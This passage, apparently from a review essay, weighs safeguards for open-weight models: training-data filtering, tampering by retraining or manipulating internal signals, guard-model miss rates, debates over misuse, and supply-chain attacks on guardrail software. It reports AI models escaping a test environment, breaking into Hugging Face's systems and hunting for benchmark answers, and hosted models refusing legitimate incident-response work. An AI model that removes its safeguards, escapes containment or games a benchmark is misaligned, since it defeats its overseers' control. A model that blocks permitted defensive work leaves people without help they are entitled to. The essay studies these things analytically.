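The clinic has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The patient asked how many tablets would do serious harm, and a nurse needs to know the answer. If the developer had filtered toxicology out of the training data, neither the stranger nor the nurse could get that answer from the model. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove, as did Glarou and Jaggi. That was sensible for an experiment, but it would make the model useless to a clinic. The outside code handles this case better because it can treat a patient's message and a nurse's query differently.

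Filtered models can still use information in the text they receive. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and tested the models with and without a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the abstract. A clinic could therefore connect a filtered model to a reference book on poisons and recover much of the knowledge that filtering removed.

Anyone else can also supply a text, which is a serious gap in the protection. Circuit breaking closed the gap in these tests, as long as nobody tampered with the model. None of the defences survived retraining combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the dangerous text with a search tool could also read it, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for a fact stated in one abstract, but less reassuring when the model helps by combining twenty papers and identifying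 which one is wrong. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether a model without the relevant knowledge but with a search tool does worse at complex real tasks than a knowledgeable one, although human experts do search better than novices.

### Tampering without retraining

Most research on tamper resistance assumes that the tamperer will retrain the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an evaluation presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that this assumption is too narrow. People who run a model themselves can also manipulate the instructions it receives or the signals passing through it without changing the weights, which takes far fewer resources than retraining.

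*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports tests on three open-weight models:

- Qwen3.5-9B, a general model from Alibaba
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining
- a version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard

The evaluation manipulated the model through its input and through its internal signals. Harmful responses increased substantially. Safeguards designed to withstand hostile retraining were still brittle against these attacks, which take fewer resources than retraining. The evaluation recommends that developers use several tiers of safeguards and test them against all three kinds of tampering before release.

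A self-destructive safeguard is triggered only by retraining, so it does nothing against a person who leaves the weights alone. In practice, that person can get past it about as easily as past a filter. This weakens the case for a sharp distinction between safeguards inside the weights and code around them.

The result is less damaging to data filtering. Harmful response rates measure whether a model complies with a request, and a model can comply without offering anything useful, like the one that mistook bone cysts for bacteria. O'Brien and colleagues also tried manipulating the inputs and internal signals of their filtered models. The models still lacked the knowledge in the harder version of the test, but manipulating the internal signals was surprisingly effective in the easier one. The researchers suspect the gain came from better guessing at multiple-choice questions, though they could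 not be sure. They warn that other attacks would probably get more out of the models than theirs did.

### How much cost is enough

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make harmful retraining hard enough to deter people. Whether they have succeeded depends on how much money and effort retraining takes, and on whom that would deter.

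Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attempt to reverse the filtering in O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost roughly $50 in computing, assuming suitable data are available. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps of retraining can almost certainly run several thousand more for very little extra money.

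They are more hopeful that the need for good data will deter tampering. The benchmark they used and its related datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and the benchmark covers only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. From this, they suggest that collecting good retraining data might cost a tamperer tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. But nobody knows how good the data must be, so their estimate of the most important cost is a guess.

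Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where data were not a bottleneck. They trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and left out viral proteins. This made the models worse on viral proteins and had almost no effect on others. Retraining on the omitted families restored the lost performance. For the largest model they tested, with 3 billion parameters, this took at most about $80 of computing. The cost was almost nothing for the smallest models and rose with size, so it might be higher for models larger than those tested.

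Costs at this level will stop some people. Someone who acts on impulse or has never trained a model may give up or turn to something else. A competent group with a few thousand dollars probably won't, unless the data are hard to get. And only one tamperer has to succeed, because if they upload the altered model, others can download it without needing any skill.

Filtering training data protects only the model trained on that data, so someone looking for the removed material can use another model. The material would become hard to find only if every developer of a comparable model filtered it out too. Developers also have to decide what to filter before training. If the filter misses too much, they may have to retrain the model from scratch, which is expensive, whereas scaffolding that works badly can be replaced the same day.

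### What scaffolding still offers a willing deployer

The test that Casper and colleagues use to select safeguards is wrong for the clinic. It favors measures that restrain people who want to remove them, but the clinic wants to keep its safeguards. Limits on the software's permissions would stop the model from doubling a dose by mistake, but data filtering would not, because the error doesn't depend on forbidden knowledge.

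Scaffolding can also help when dangerous information reaches a model through its input, which filtering the training data does not prevent. A guard model can screen the documents a search tool retrieves before the main model sees them. On the clinic's machines, this would add some protection to even the best-filtered model. The two safeguards also seldom compete for the same people's time, because any deployer can install a guard model but only the original developer can filter the training data.

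A guard model's value depends on its accuracy, and some do poorly on the subjects that cause the most concern. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found that ShieldGemma-9B, a widely available guard model, detected only 50.9% of prompts about biological security. Another, Llama-Guard-3-8B, detected 84.5% but also blocked 11.3% of harmless requests.

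## The view that easy alignment tools also serve harmful aims

Guard models may become more accurate, and goals written in plain English may steer agents as well as Herd hopes. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, the philosopher Inchul Yum (2024) argues that this kind of success would also be dangerous, because a tool that makes it easier to align an AI system with its user's intentions also works for users with harmful intentions. He agrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that language agents are easier to align, but objects to their argument that this makes a catastrophe less likely.

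### Yum's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI systems with human intentions.
2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI systems with intentions that are likely to harm humanity.
3. If so, people are more likely to build harmful AI systems, and the language agent strategy will probably do more harm than good.

Yum takes the claim that language agents make alignment easier from his opponents, who can't reject it without giving up their own case. He doesn't test the claim, so his argument depends on their method working. If it doesn't work, part of his argument still holds, because more people will try to build harmful systems if they believe alignment has become easy, whether or not they succeed.

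The argument that tools for good aims also serve bad ones seems especially strong for scaffolding, because a language agent keeps its goal as a sentence in a file, and typing a harmful sentence takes no more skill than typing a kind one. Whoever set up ChaosGPT only had to give AutoGPT a different goal. Yum gives the example of someone who wants to mislead the public and can now produce thousands or millions of fake news articles tailored to that purpose. Yum also includes people without malice, such as teenagers acting for fun, people who give an agent reckless orders while drunk, and a well-meaning supporter of a political party who doesn't know that its leaders are malicious.

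The step fails if the model follows the clinic's instructions but refuses the stranger's, or if it lacks the knowledge that the stranger's project needs. Refusals are easy to remove from downloaded weights, but missing knowledge takes more work to put back.

Yum gives two reasons to expect an increase in harmful systems. First, many people already want them, including armies seeking autonomous weapons, governments seeking to control their own populations, and criminals looking for legal loopholes. Some states would also build them for fear that a rival will do so first. Second, a system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful, so it will attract people with bad projects as well as good ones.

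Easy alignment tools help people with harmful aims only where difficulty controlling the model was holding them back. That difficulty probably doesn't stop people from producing fake news, since a model that occasionally wanders off the subject can still write plenty of usable articles. It might stop a gang from using an agent to run a fraud over several weeks, because an agent that loses track of the plan or writes to the wrong victim could get the gang caught.

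### Why he thinks the harm may outweigh the good

The "official claim" Yum defends is that language agents increase misuse. He also argues that they do more harm than good, a claim that needs much more support, but he describes that argument as speculative and closer to futurology than to philosophy.

That case rests partly on the claim that an engineered disease could end humanity in a single event, while no benefit of AI guarantees that humanity survives for ever. Yum borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, which may contain a ball that destroys the civilisation drawing it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Yum thinks language agents may be more dangerous than earlier technologies, though not necessarily the technology that destroys civilisation.

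He also expects harmful uses to spread faster. A system that detects cancer has to pass tests and win approval before hospitals adopt it, while a scammer needs neither. Finally, he thinks it is easier to cause damage than to sustain benefits. A diagnostic tool needs continual work as diseases change, whereas a new weapon is hard to get rid of once it exists.

Each of these points is plausible, but none shows how much difference language agents make. Yum calls it too rash to conclude that people should avoid language agents entirely, and asks instead for separate measures against dangerous people and dangerous AI systems. He also argues that anyone unsure how the balance will turn out still has a reason to worry.

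### Four objections

Yum doubts that his concern could be met by letting only responsible people use language agents, because hackers steal code, insiders already have it, and untrustworthy people can pretend to be trustworthy until they get access. Restricting access isn't an option for open-weight models, since the developer has already given the model to everyone.

Developers could also build in protections against malicious use, but Yum replies that people get around them. He cites a journalist who couldn't get ChatGPT to write a phishing email, then easily got a convincing note from "tech support" urging her editor to install an update. He accepts that some protections make misuse harder, and says only that nobody has a comprehensive plan. His reply is stronger for open-weight models than for ChatGPT, given the evidence on tampering, though careful filtering of training data may be a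 partial exception.

Yum rejects the possible objection that misaligned AI is already so dangerous that malicious use adds little. He argues that failures of alignment are often harmless, whereas a system that faithfully pursues a destructive aim is nearly always dangerous. His examples of harmless failures include a program that wrote nonsensical Christmas carols and a virtual assistant that gave unhelpful answers about where to find cheese.

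The remaining objection is that malicious people already do well enough without language agents, so easier alignment mainly helps everybody else. Yum thinks that, among them, the largest gains would go to those who can't program well enough to build a system. He is less sure about powerful organisations, but suggests that they would benefit too. A group that wants to use AI to design a biological weapon may hesitate for fear of an unintended error, but might go ahead if it could read the agent's plans in English. This is a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who present readable plans as one of the main safety advantages of language agents.

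### Kirk-Giannini's reply

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepts that malicious use is a serious danger, and that reducing the risk of misalignment may sometimes increase the risk of misuse. He and Goldstein had deliberately left malicious use out of their original argument. He still rejects the conclusion that language agents, or successful alignment methods in general, are likely to make the world less safe.

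His main complaint is about what Yum compares. Yum lists seven good and seven bad outcomes of well-aligned AI, and argues that the bad ones weigh more. Kirk-Giannini says that the comparison should be with what would happen otherwise. To a first approximation, an alignment strategy improves safety if

P(safe outcome, given the strategy) > P(safe outcome, given the baseline),

where the baseline is AI research continuing at its normal rate without any alignment strategy.

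Many entries in Yum's table matter little to this comparison. Surveillance and cancer detection, for example, depend on progress in computer vision and basic language models, which will probably come whether or not anyone solves alignment. An outcome should count only to the extent that the strategy changes how likely or how good it is.

Kirk-Giannini also objects that the table omits the catastrophe alignment is supposed to prevent, in which people lose control of an advanced AI. To show net harm, Yum would need to argue that easier alignment increases the expected harm from misuse more than it reduces the expected harm from such a loss of control. He comes closest when he remarks that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who worry about catastrophe have in mind advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended, not failures like mistranslated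 names.

| Claim | How firmly Yum holds it | Kirk-Giannini's position |
|---|---|---|
| Language agents make alignment easier | Grants it to his opponents | Agrees |
| They also make alignment with harmful aims easier | Firmly | Does not dispute it |
| People will therefore build more harmful systems | Firmly | Accepts that misuse may rise, but says many listed harms would happen anyway |
| The overall effect is probably bad | As speculation | Rejects the argument for it |

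So the reply weakens the case for net harm but doesn't refute the warning about misuse. It doesn't prove that language agents are good for safety overall, and Kirk-Giannini offers it only as grounds for scepticism about Yum's conclusion.

The more likely someone thinks a misalignment catastrophe is, the more reason they have to side with Kirk-Giannini over Yum. In a cautious 2023 estimate by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, language agents reduce the risk of such a catastrophe from about 10% to 1.9%, assuming that somebody builds AGI. If a catastrophe through misuse would be equally bad, language agents would have to make one more likely by about eight percentage points to cancel that benefit. If the misalignment risk instead fell from 1% to 0.2%, a rise of 0.8 points would be enough. Neither Kirk-Giannini nor Yum estimates how much misuse would increase.

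Anyone can already download a capable model and free software for running it as an agent. The added risk of releasing a scaffolding package today therefore depends on what it would let someone do that they couldn't do before.

### Whose intentions count

Much of the disagreement arises because "alignment" can mean alignment with what a system's user intends or with the interests of everyone the system affects. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe alignment more precisely as a match between a system's goals and those of some group, which they call the alignment target. This might be the designers, the users or all of humanity.

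A debt collector could download the same model and scaffolding as the clinic and use them to write letters that frighten people into paying money they don't owe. The agent would draft a letter, a reviewer would check whether it will frighten the recipient, and the agent would improve the draft. The system would be well aligned with the debt collector, but its alignment target would exclude the recipients' interests.

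Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that Yum's kind of argument does not follow from the meaning of "alignment" alone, because if the target includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside it. They think it is possible in principle to reduce misalignment risk without increasing misuse. They are pessimistic about achieving this in practice because many different people can apply alignment techniques to a model, and any of them may replace its original goals with their own. They consider publishing the weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because it gives everyone the fullest access. Their paper is mainly about AGI, though they suggest a milder version of the same tradeoff might exist for current systems.

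For an open-weight model, scaffolding written in the public interest can therefore only be a default. A package's author can include a policy that protects third parties, but the debt collector can delete it. The default still has some value, because the drunk, careless and misinformed people on Yum's list may never open the policy file and so leave the protection on, but it does little against someone who has thought about what he wants.

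Corrigibility, which Herd puts first among an agent's goals, brings the same difficulty. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that someone who can correct a system can also repurpose it. They distinguish a system whose goals match its user's at one moment from one whose goals keep matching as the user changes their mind. The second kind is better suited to long and elaborate misuse. An agent that reads its goal from an editable file is closer to the second kind, if it does what the file says.

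Alignment techniques also differ in how useful they are to a malicious user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that training a model to be helpful and honest can make it more dangerous in the wrong hands, while training it to be harmless counteracts this. They quote Anthropic's acknowledgement, in its paper on constitutional AI, that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Methods that add patterns to a model's internal signals can make it either more or less honest, and anyone with the weights can try them. Work on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, cannot be misused as directly.

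The same distinction applies to scaffolding. A guard model that only blocks dangerous requests gives the debt collector nothing he wants, but a reviewer that finds the weaknesses in a plan could be very useful to him.

### Reviews that also make agents more capable

Herd's case for independent review depends on its usefulness, since he expects developers to adopt it for commercial reasons. But a fraudster could drop the review's question about harm and keep the one about whether the plan will work.

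In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, Herd suggests using Tree of Thoughts to improve reviews. The method is his main example of better reasoning through scaffolding, and it raised GPT-4's score on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. He acknowledges that it would improve planning too, and calls progress in models and their tools "a double-edged sword". The method also writes out several lines of reasoning, which at least gives a reviewer more to read.

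Herd's example is a well-documented case of code around a model unlocking abilities that the model barely displays alone, but it does not document any harm. A number puzzle has a definite answer that is easy to check, and most of the work in a fraud or an attack does not, so the example by itself is little evidence of how much such code would help a criminal.

The effect on safety depends on whether the agent or the reviewer improves more. If better scaffolding makes an agent's harmful plans harder to recognise, the reviewer has to improve to catch as many of them as before. On the clinic's machines, the agent and the reviewer use the same improvements, so safety could improve or worsen. On the stranger's laptop, no reviewer is looking for harm, so the improvements only help him carry out his plans.

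People who work on these agents have delayed publishing because of this risk. Herd notes that one writer, who posts as Ozyrus, held back a piece for more than a year to avoid advancing capabilities. Herd published his own proposal partly to invite criticism before advising safety-minded people to work on making agents more capable. Delaying achieves less when other developers are working on similar scaffolding for commercial reasons. A safety researcher who releases a good planning and review system mainly speeds up the arrival of something companies would probably have built anyway, though it is hard to say by how much.

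### Guard models that enforce a censor's rules

Censorship is the clearest case of a user's intentions differing from the public interest, because a censor can use guardrail software exactly as its makers designed it. A guard model that takes a written policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can apply a rule against bomb-making instructions, but a censor can also give it a rule against mentioning a strike, a banned religion or a minister's bank account.

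A censor can use this design as easily as a small organisation can. He can rewrite a page of instructions and enforce the new version the same day. He may also catch people who avoid the obvious words, since the model can reason about what a message means.

Censors can also tolerate mistakes that would make a guard model unusable elsewhere. The clinic would soon tire of a filter that, like Llama-Guard-3-8B, blocked about one harmless request in nine. A government that wants people to stop discussing a subject may not mind if the filter also blocks some harmless conversations. It may even prefer a filter that makes people nervous about what they are allowed to say.

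A guard model may be more durable as a tool of censorship than as a protection against a hostile user, because whoever controls the machine decides whether the guard runs. A censor who controls a national chat service wants to keep the filter, and the people using the service can't switch it off.

This argument is based on how the software works, not on a documented case. Yum lists population control among the motives for building harmful AI and surveillance among its possible harms, but gives no example of someone using a safety filter for political purposes. Kirk-Giannini's question about the baseline also applies, because governments blocked words and websites long before language models existed. The added harm is whatever guard models do beyond that. They could plausibly make censorship cheaper and more precise, particularly for small governments and companies that couldn't build such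 a system themselves.

The clinic could gradually end up doing this without a government's help. A manager might add a line to the policy telling the software to flag messages that threaten legal action, so that someone senior can reply. Later he might have the code hold those messages back. Patients could not tell which rules the software was applying.

### When attackers compromise the guardrail software

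Whoever adds scaffolding to a model also adds software that somebody else wrote, and attackers have already exploited this. The company Guardrails AI publishes a free package for checking language models' inputs and outputs. According to OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), an advisory in a public vulnerability database, an attacker uploaded a malicious version of the package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, on the evening of May 11, 2026.

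Security researchers spotted the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project, but the release could still have done serious damage to anyone who installed it in the meantime. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) describes code that steals credentials, tries to stay on the machine, and then spreads to every other package it can access. The maintainers told people who had installed it to treat their computers as potentially compromised and replace any passwords and keys stored there.

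The Guardrails AI maintainers found no evidence that data had left through their own systems, but malware can send what it steals directly to the attackers without passing through those systems. OSV's advisory gives no number of victims. It describes theft, whereas an attacker who quietly changed what the filter let through would do a different kind of damage, perhaps one that is harder to notice.

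Guardrails AI doesn't seem to have been a special target. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes a wider campaign that also hit the software company UiPath, the search project OpenSearch, and 42 packages in TanStack, a collection of web development tools. Security firms linked the campaign to a group known as TeamPCP. Deployers face the same risk from guardrail software as from other popular packages.

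LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests between an organisation's programs and various language models, is a related case because it sits where a deployer might also put a filter. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026. In March, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, reported in *Security Townhall Updates* that two malicious versions had been available for about 40 minutes. Even this short exposure seems to have had wide effects. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) says that the security firm Hudson Rock later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

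LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) afterwards announced a new release system with isolated environments and stronger security checks. But on October 21, attackers published another malicious version, which stayed on PyPI for an hour and three-quarters. Help Net Security reports that they used one engineer's account to change the release process and start the release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete the records. A second person's approval is meant to catch bad changes, but it can't when the same attacker controls both accounts. Herd's reviewer has a similar weakness when it shares the planner's blind spots.

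The October attack also shows how safety measures can create something worth stealing. LiteLLM believes the attackers took the engineers' access tokens from the logs of an internal system exposed to the internet. The logs contained the tokens because the system recorded a coding assistant's responses, which sometimes included them. Deployers keep logs to investigate misuse. At the clinic, such logs would also contain patients' messages.

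A clinic that chose an open-weight model to keep its records in the building therefore needs to be careful about the code it puts around that model. It can stay on a version that others have checked instead of installing each new release at once, but it would then also get security fixes later. Anyone who had stayed on the previous version of Guardrails AI avoided the May attack. Simple permissions built into the operating system add no new supplier, which is one reason to prefer limits on actions over more elaborate scaffolding.

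### Filters that give false assurance

A filter can also make a deployer less safe if it leads people to drop other precautions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in a footnote that an alignment technique may work fairly well without being reliable enough, which gives people a false impression of safety, and their lack of caution makes misuse easier. They set this problem aside as different from their main subject and give no example of it.

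Here is an invented example of how it could happen at the clinic. Suppose 100 messages a year need urgent attention, and a nurse who reads everything misses 10 of them. The clinic installs a guard model that misses 20. If the nurse still reads everything and the two make unrelated mistakes, both will miss only about 2 of the same messages. But if the manager has the nurse read only what the guard model flags, at least 20 will be missed, twice as many as without the model.

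The risk is greatest where a filter performs much worse than its users assume. ShieldGemma-9B detected only about half of the prompts about biological security in the evaluation described earlier. A deployer who knew that could add another check, but one who knew only that a large company had published the filter might reasonably expect it to cover such an important subject. The evaluation measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that anybody relied on the filter and came to harm.

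The problem also arises in public debate, where a developer can truthfully say that an open-weight model comes with a guard model, even if a stranger runs a copy without it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have a related worry about the word "alignment". Leading AI companies tend to define it broadly, in terms of human goals or values, while the techniques in use may serve a much narrower group. They fear that this could make products sound safer than they are, though they admit they are speculating about motives.

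False assurance can encourage malicious people too. The weapons group in Yum's hypothetical goes ahead because it can read the agent's plans and thinks it has the agent under control. If the group is wrong, it may cause an accident as well as commit a crime. Scaffolding that looks more reliable than it is could therefore increase misuse while doing little to prevent accidents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recognise this as a possible result of partial alignment in general.

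In the closest documented case, some of the malicious TanStack packages in the May campaign carried valid attestations, which are signed records of how and where a package was built. A researcher at the security firm StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News, called this the first documented case of its kind for a worm in npm, the main store of JavaScript packages. The attestations were genuine because the attackers had published through the project's own release process. They correctly showed where the packages came from, but a programmer who took them as proof of safety would have installed the malware.

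## The view that wide access to models and safety tools makes people safer

Security researchers caught the malicious version of Guardrails AI within about two hours, which was possible because anyone can download and read the packages on PyPI. Supporters of open-weight models hope that if many people can examine a model, some of them will similarly find its faults. Supporters also argue that deployers know best which rules their own system should follow, and that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use.

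### What outsiders can find

Much of the evidence on safeguards exists because researchers could download the models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, for example, manipulated signals inside three open-weight models. With a hosted model, outsiders can only send text and read the replies, and the company may change the model before another team can repeat the test.

The comparison with open-source software has limits, though. A programmer who finds a bug can often point to the faulty line and post a corrected one, but a tester who gets a dangerous answer out of a model usually can't say which of its billions of weights to change.

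### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in performance. Reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group of technology companies responded with Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first, and the list later grew to about 270, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

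Most of the letter is about economics. Businesses and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own or depending on a single supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open models let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

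The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of a model's weights once they release it, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argue that a ban would be the wrong response, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks.

They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with that concession, because by the time a released model has demonstrably hurt people, it is too late to withdraw it.

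### Amodei's reply

Critics accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. On July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that it had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

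Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. Publishing the weights would not change this danger. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may be riskier on this second count, because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.

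He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he rejects the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

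The signatories had been more careful than this suggests. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they didn't claim outright that defenders gain more than attackers. The two sides differ most clearly on what they would do before a release. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the results should be the basis for judging whether open models pose a greater risk. He adds that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

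Both sides have money at stake, so it isn't surprising that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon support openness and Anthropic has doubts about it. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers.

### How Hugging Face investigated an attack on itself

Supporters of openness got their best example on July 16, a week before the letter, when the model hub Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of its processing machines. From there, the attacker collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal groups of servers.

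The company wanted language models to help make sense of a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first tried closed models through commercial services. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked.

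Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own servers. The model helped staff work out the order of events, list the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left the company's machines.

At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a restricted test environment and searched for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI also confirmed that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with open models before the two companies made contact. An open-weight model therefore helped defend against an attack by a closed developer's models. This supports the signatories' point that closed models are not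 inherently safe, though it is no evidence about how often attackers use open ones.

### Filters that cannot tell defence from attack

An investigator who wants to know what a piece of malicious code does and a criminal who wants to improve it send the same code. A better classifier can help when the surrounding text shows the purpose, but often the text doesn't show who is asking or why. Knowing who is asking helps, just as it helps the clinic to know whether a question about overdoses comes from a patient or a nurse.

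Companies that host models have to find out who their users are. Anthropic already had the Cyber Verification Program for this around the time of the attack. It separates work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from work with legitimate defensive uses, which verified users can apply to have unblocked. In July, the safeguards page describing this covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, not Fable. Anthropic's current program has a tier for defenders that includes incident response and malware analysis. OpenAI also refuses fewer requests from defenders it has vetted.

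The security researcher Helton reports in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that he passed vetting a few days after registering. That delay is fine for planned work but too long for a company that first applies during an attack. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run locally before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends that security teams test hosted models on real malicious files in advance.

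Defenders can also lose access to a hosted model through no fault of their own. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter in June asking the Trump administration to reverse its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model that a company runs on its own servers keeps working during such disputes.

Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can block legitimate work when it is most urgent, and that an open-weight model was good enough for this particular job. We can't tell from one case how often either happens. We also can't tell how many attackers the same safeguards stopped, since nobody publishes incident reports about attacks that a refusal prevented. Researchers would need to know both how often safeguards block legitimate work and how many attackers they stop to judge whether they do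 more good than harm.

The case also includes no comparison with a hosted model whose provider had vetted the company beforehand. The clinic lacks the servers and specialists that Hugging Face had. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a small firm could analyse an attack with a much smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four fairly affordable machines, but neither reported a test.

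Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Open models give any stranger with a laptop the same freedom. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### Whether restrictions push people out of sight

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting capable weights for everyone to keep them from attackers may make people less safe. If a government restricts open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects more people to use AI secretly, countries without their own computing to depend more on foreign companies, and some demand to move to providers outside Western regulation.

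The argument holds only if enough people defy the restriction. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 organisations run an open-weight model, 100 of them without safeguards. After a ban, 850 switch to a monitored service and 150 carry on in secret without safeguards. Total use of the model falls by 85%, but unprotected use rises by half. If only 40 carry on, unprotected use falls by 60%. A cheap, supervised alternative could reduce the number who carry on, and Gomes accepts that restrictions work better when governments provide one.

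He has good evidence that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show how many would evade a government restriction on model weights. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The first case concerns hardware and the second company rules, and neither shows how many people obeyed.

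His point about dependence is easier to support. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI work needs. A hospital elsewhere may have to choose between running a modest model on its own machines and sending patient records abroad. Our clinic chose to run its own model for privacy, but other institutions may have no choice if they can't download weights.

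Gomes wants openness with controls, some of them built into chips. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs and regularly confirm that they were following the rules. The most capable models would run only as verified installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. This might keep safeguards in place where removable software can't, but most of it is a long way off. Older chips would stay outside the system for years. Most existing secure hardware relies on general-purpose processors, which in tests he cites were on average about 12 times slower than graphics chips.

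He also warns that governments could use such controls to monitor research or shut down computing they dislike. He would therefore require several parties to approve any enforcement, with records that independent auditors could check. Even with these safeguards, his proposal would still restrict access to the most capable models, although he offers it as an alternative to restricting access.

### Safeguards that fit local rules

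Openness could also improve safety by letting deployers replace a developer's general rules with their own, since no developer can anticipate every deployer's needs. Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal of this kind at IBM in *Alignment Studio*. They pointed out that a medical service may not want its model to treat the names of body parts as profanity, and that a grocery shop may want its chatbot to avoid mentioning poisonous foods.

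Their system starts from a written policy and has three parts:

- "Framers" turn the policy into training examples.
- "Instructors" use the examples to fine-tune the model, and let the deployer decide which rules matter more when they conflict.
- "Auditors" test the result, partly by having people compare its answers with those of the original model.

The team tried the method on IBM's code of business conduct, a 46-page document with 306 enforceable policies. Other language models generated about 100,000 training examples from the document, and about 76,000 remained after the team removed badly formed ones and set some aside for testing. After training on these examples, IBM's Granite model gave more specific answers. When an employee asked which inside information about a new IBM fund he could send his brother, the original model explained what inside information is, while the tuned model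 told him not to send any.

This demonstration uses a few chosen examples and reports no error rates. The method also changes the weights, so it isn't scaffolding. Achintalwar and colleagues said that deployers can align a model further only if it is open, but companies such as OpenAI also let customers fine-tune some closed models. A clinic could now get part of the benefit more easily by writing a policy for a guard model. Still, with an open model, the clinic can fine-tune the model or add a guard model without a provider's approval, and can adapt the model to a language or legal system that the developer neglected.

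*Alignment Studio* lists a Chinese requirement that generated content reflect core socialist values among its examples of local rules. Achintalwar and colleagues say they may not agree with every example but shouldn't impose their values on others. That position is coherent, but it leaves censors as free as clinics to align models with their own rules.

### When nobody can recall the model

The clinic partly benefits from the fact that a developer cannot recall a published model. After weeks of testing its policy against one model, the clinic can keep that model for as long as it likes, whereas a company could change or retire a hosted one. If an audit finds a serious flaw, the clinic can replace its own copy, the only one its patients depend on. The objection that published models cannot be recalled therefore only slightly weakens the case for local alignment. It matters much more to the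 claim that publishing a model makes people safer overall, because the clinic's good policy does not affect copies elsewhere.

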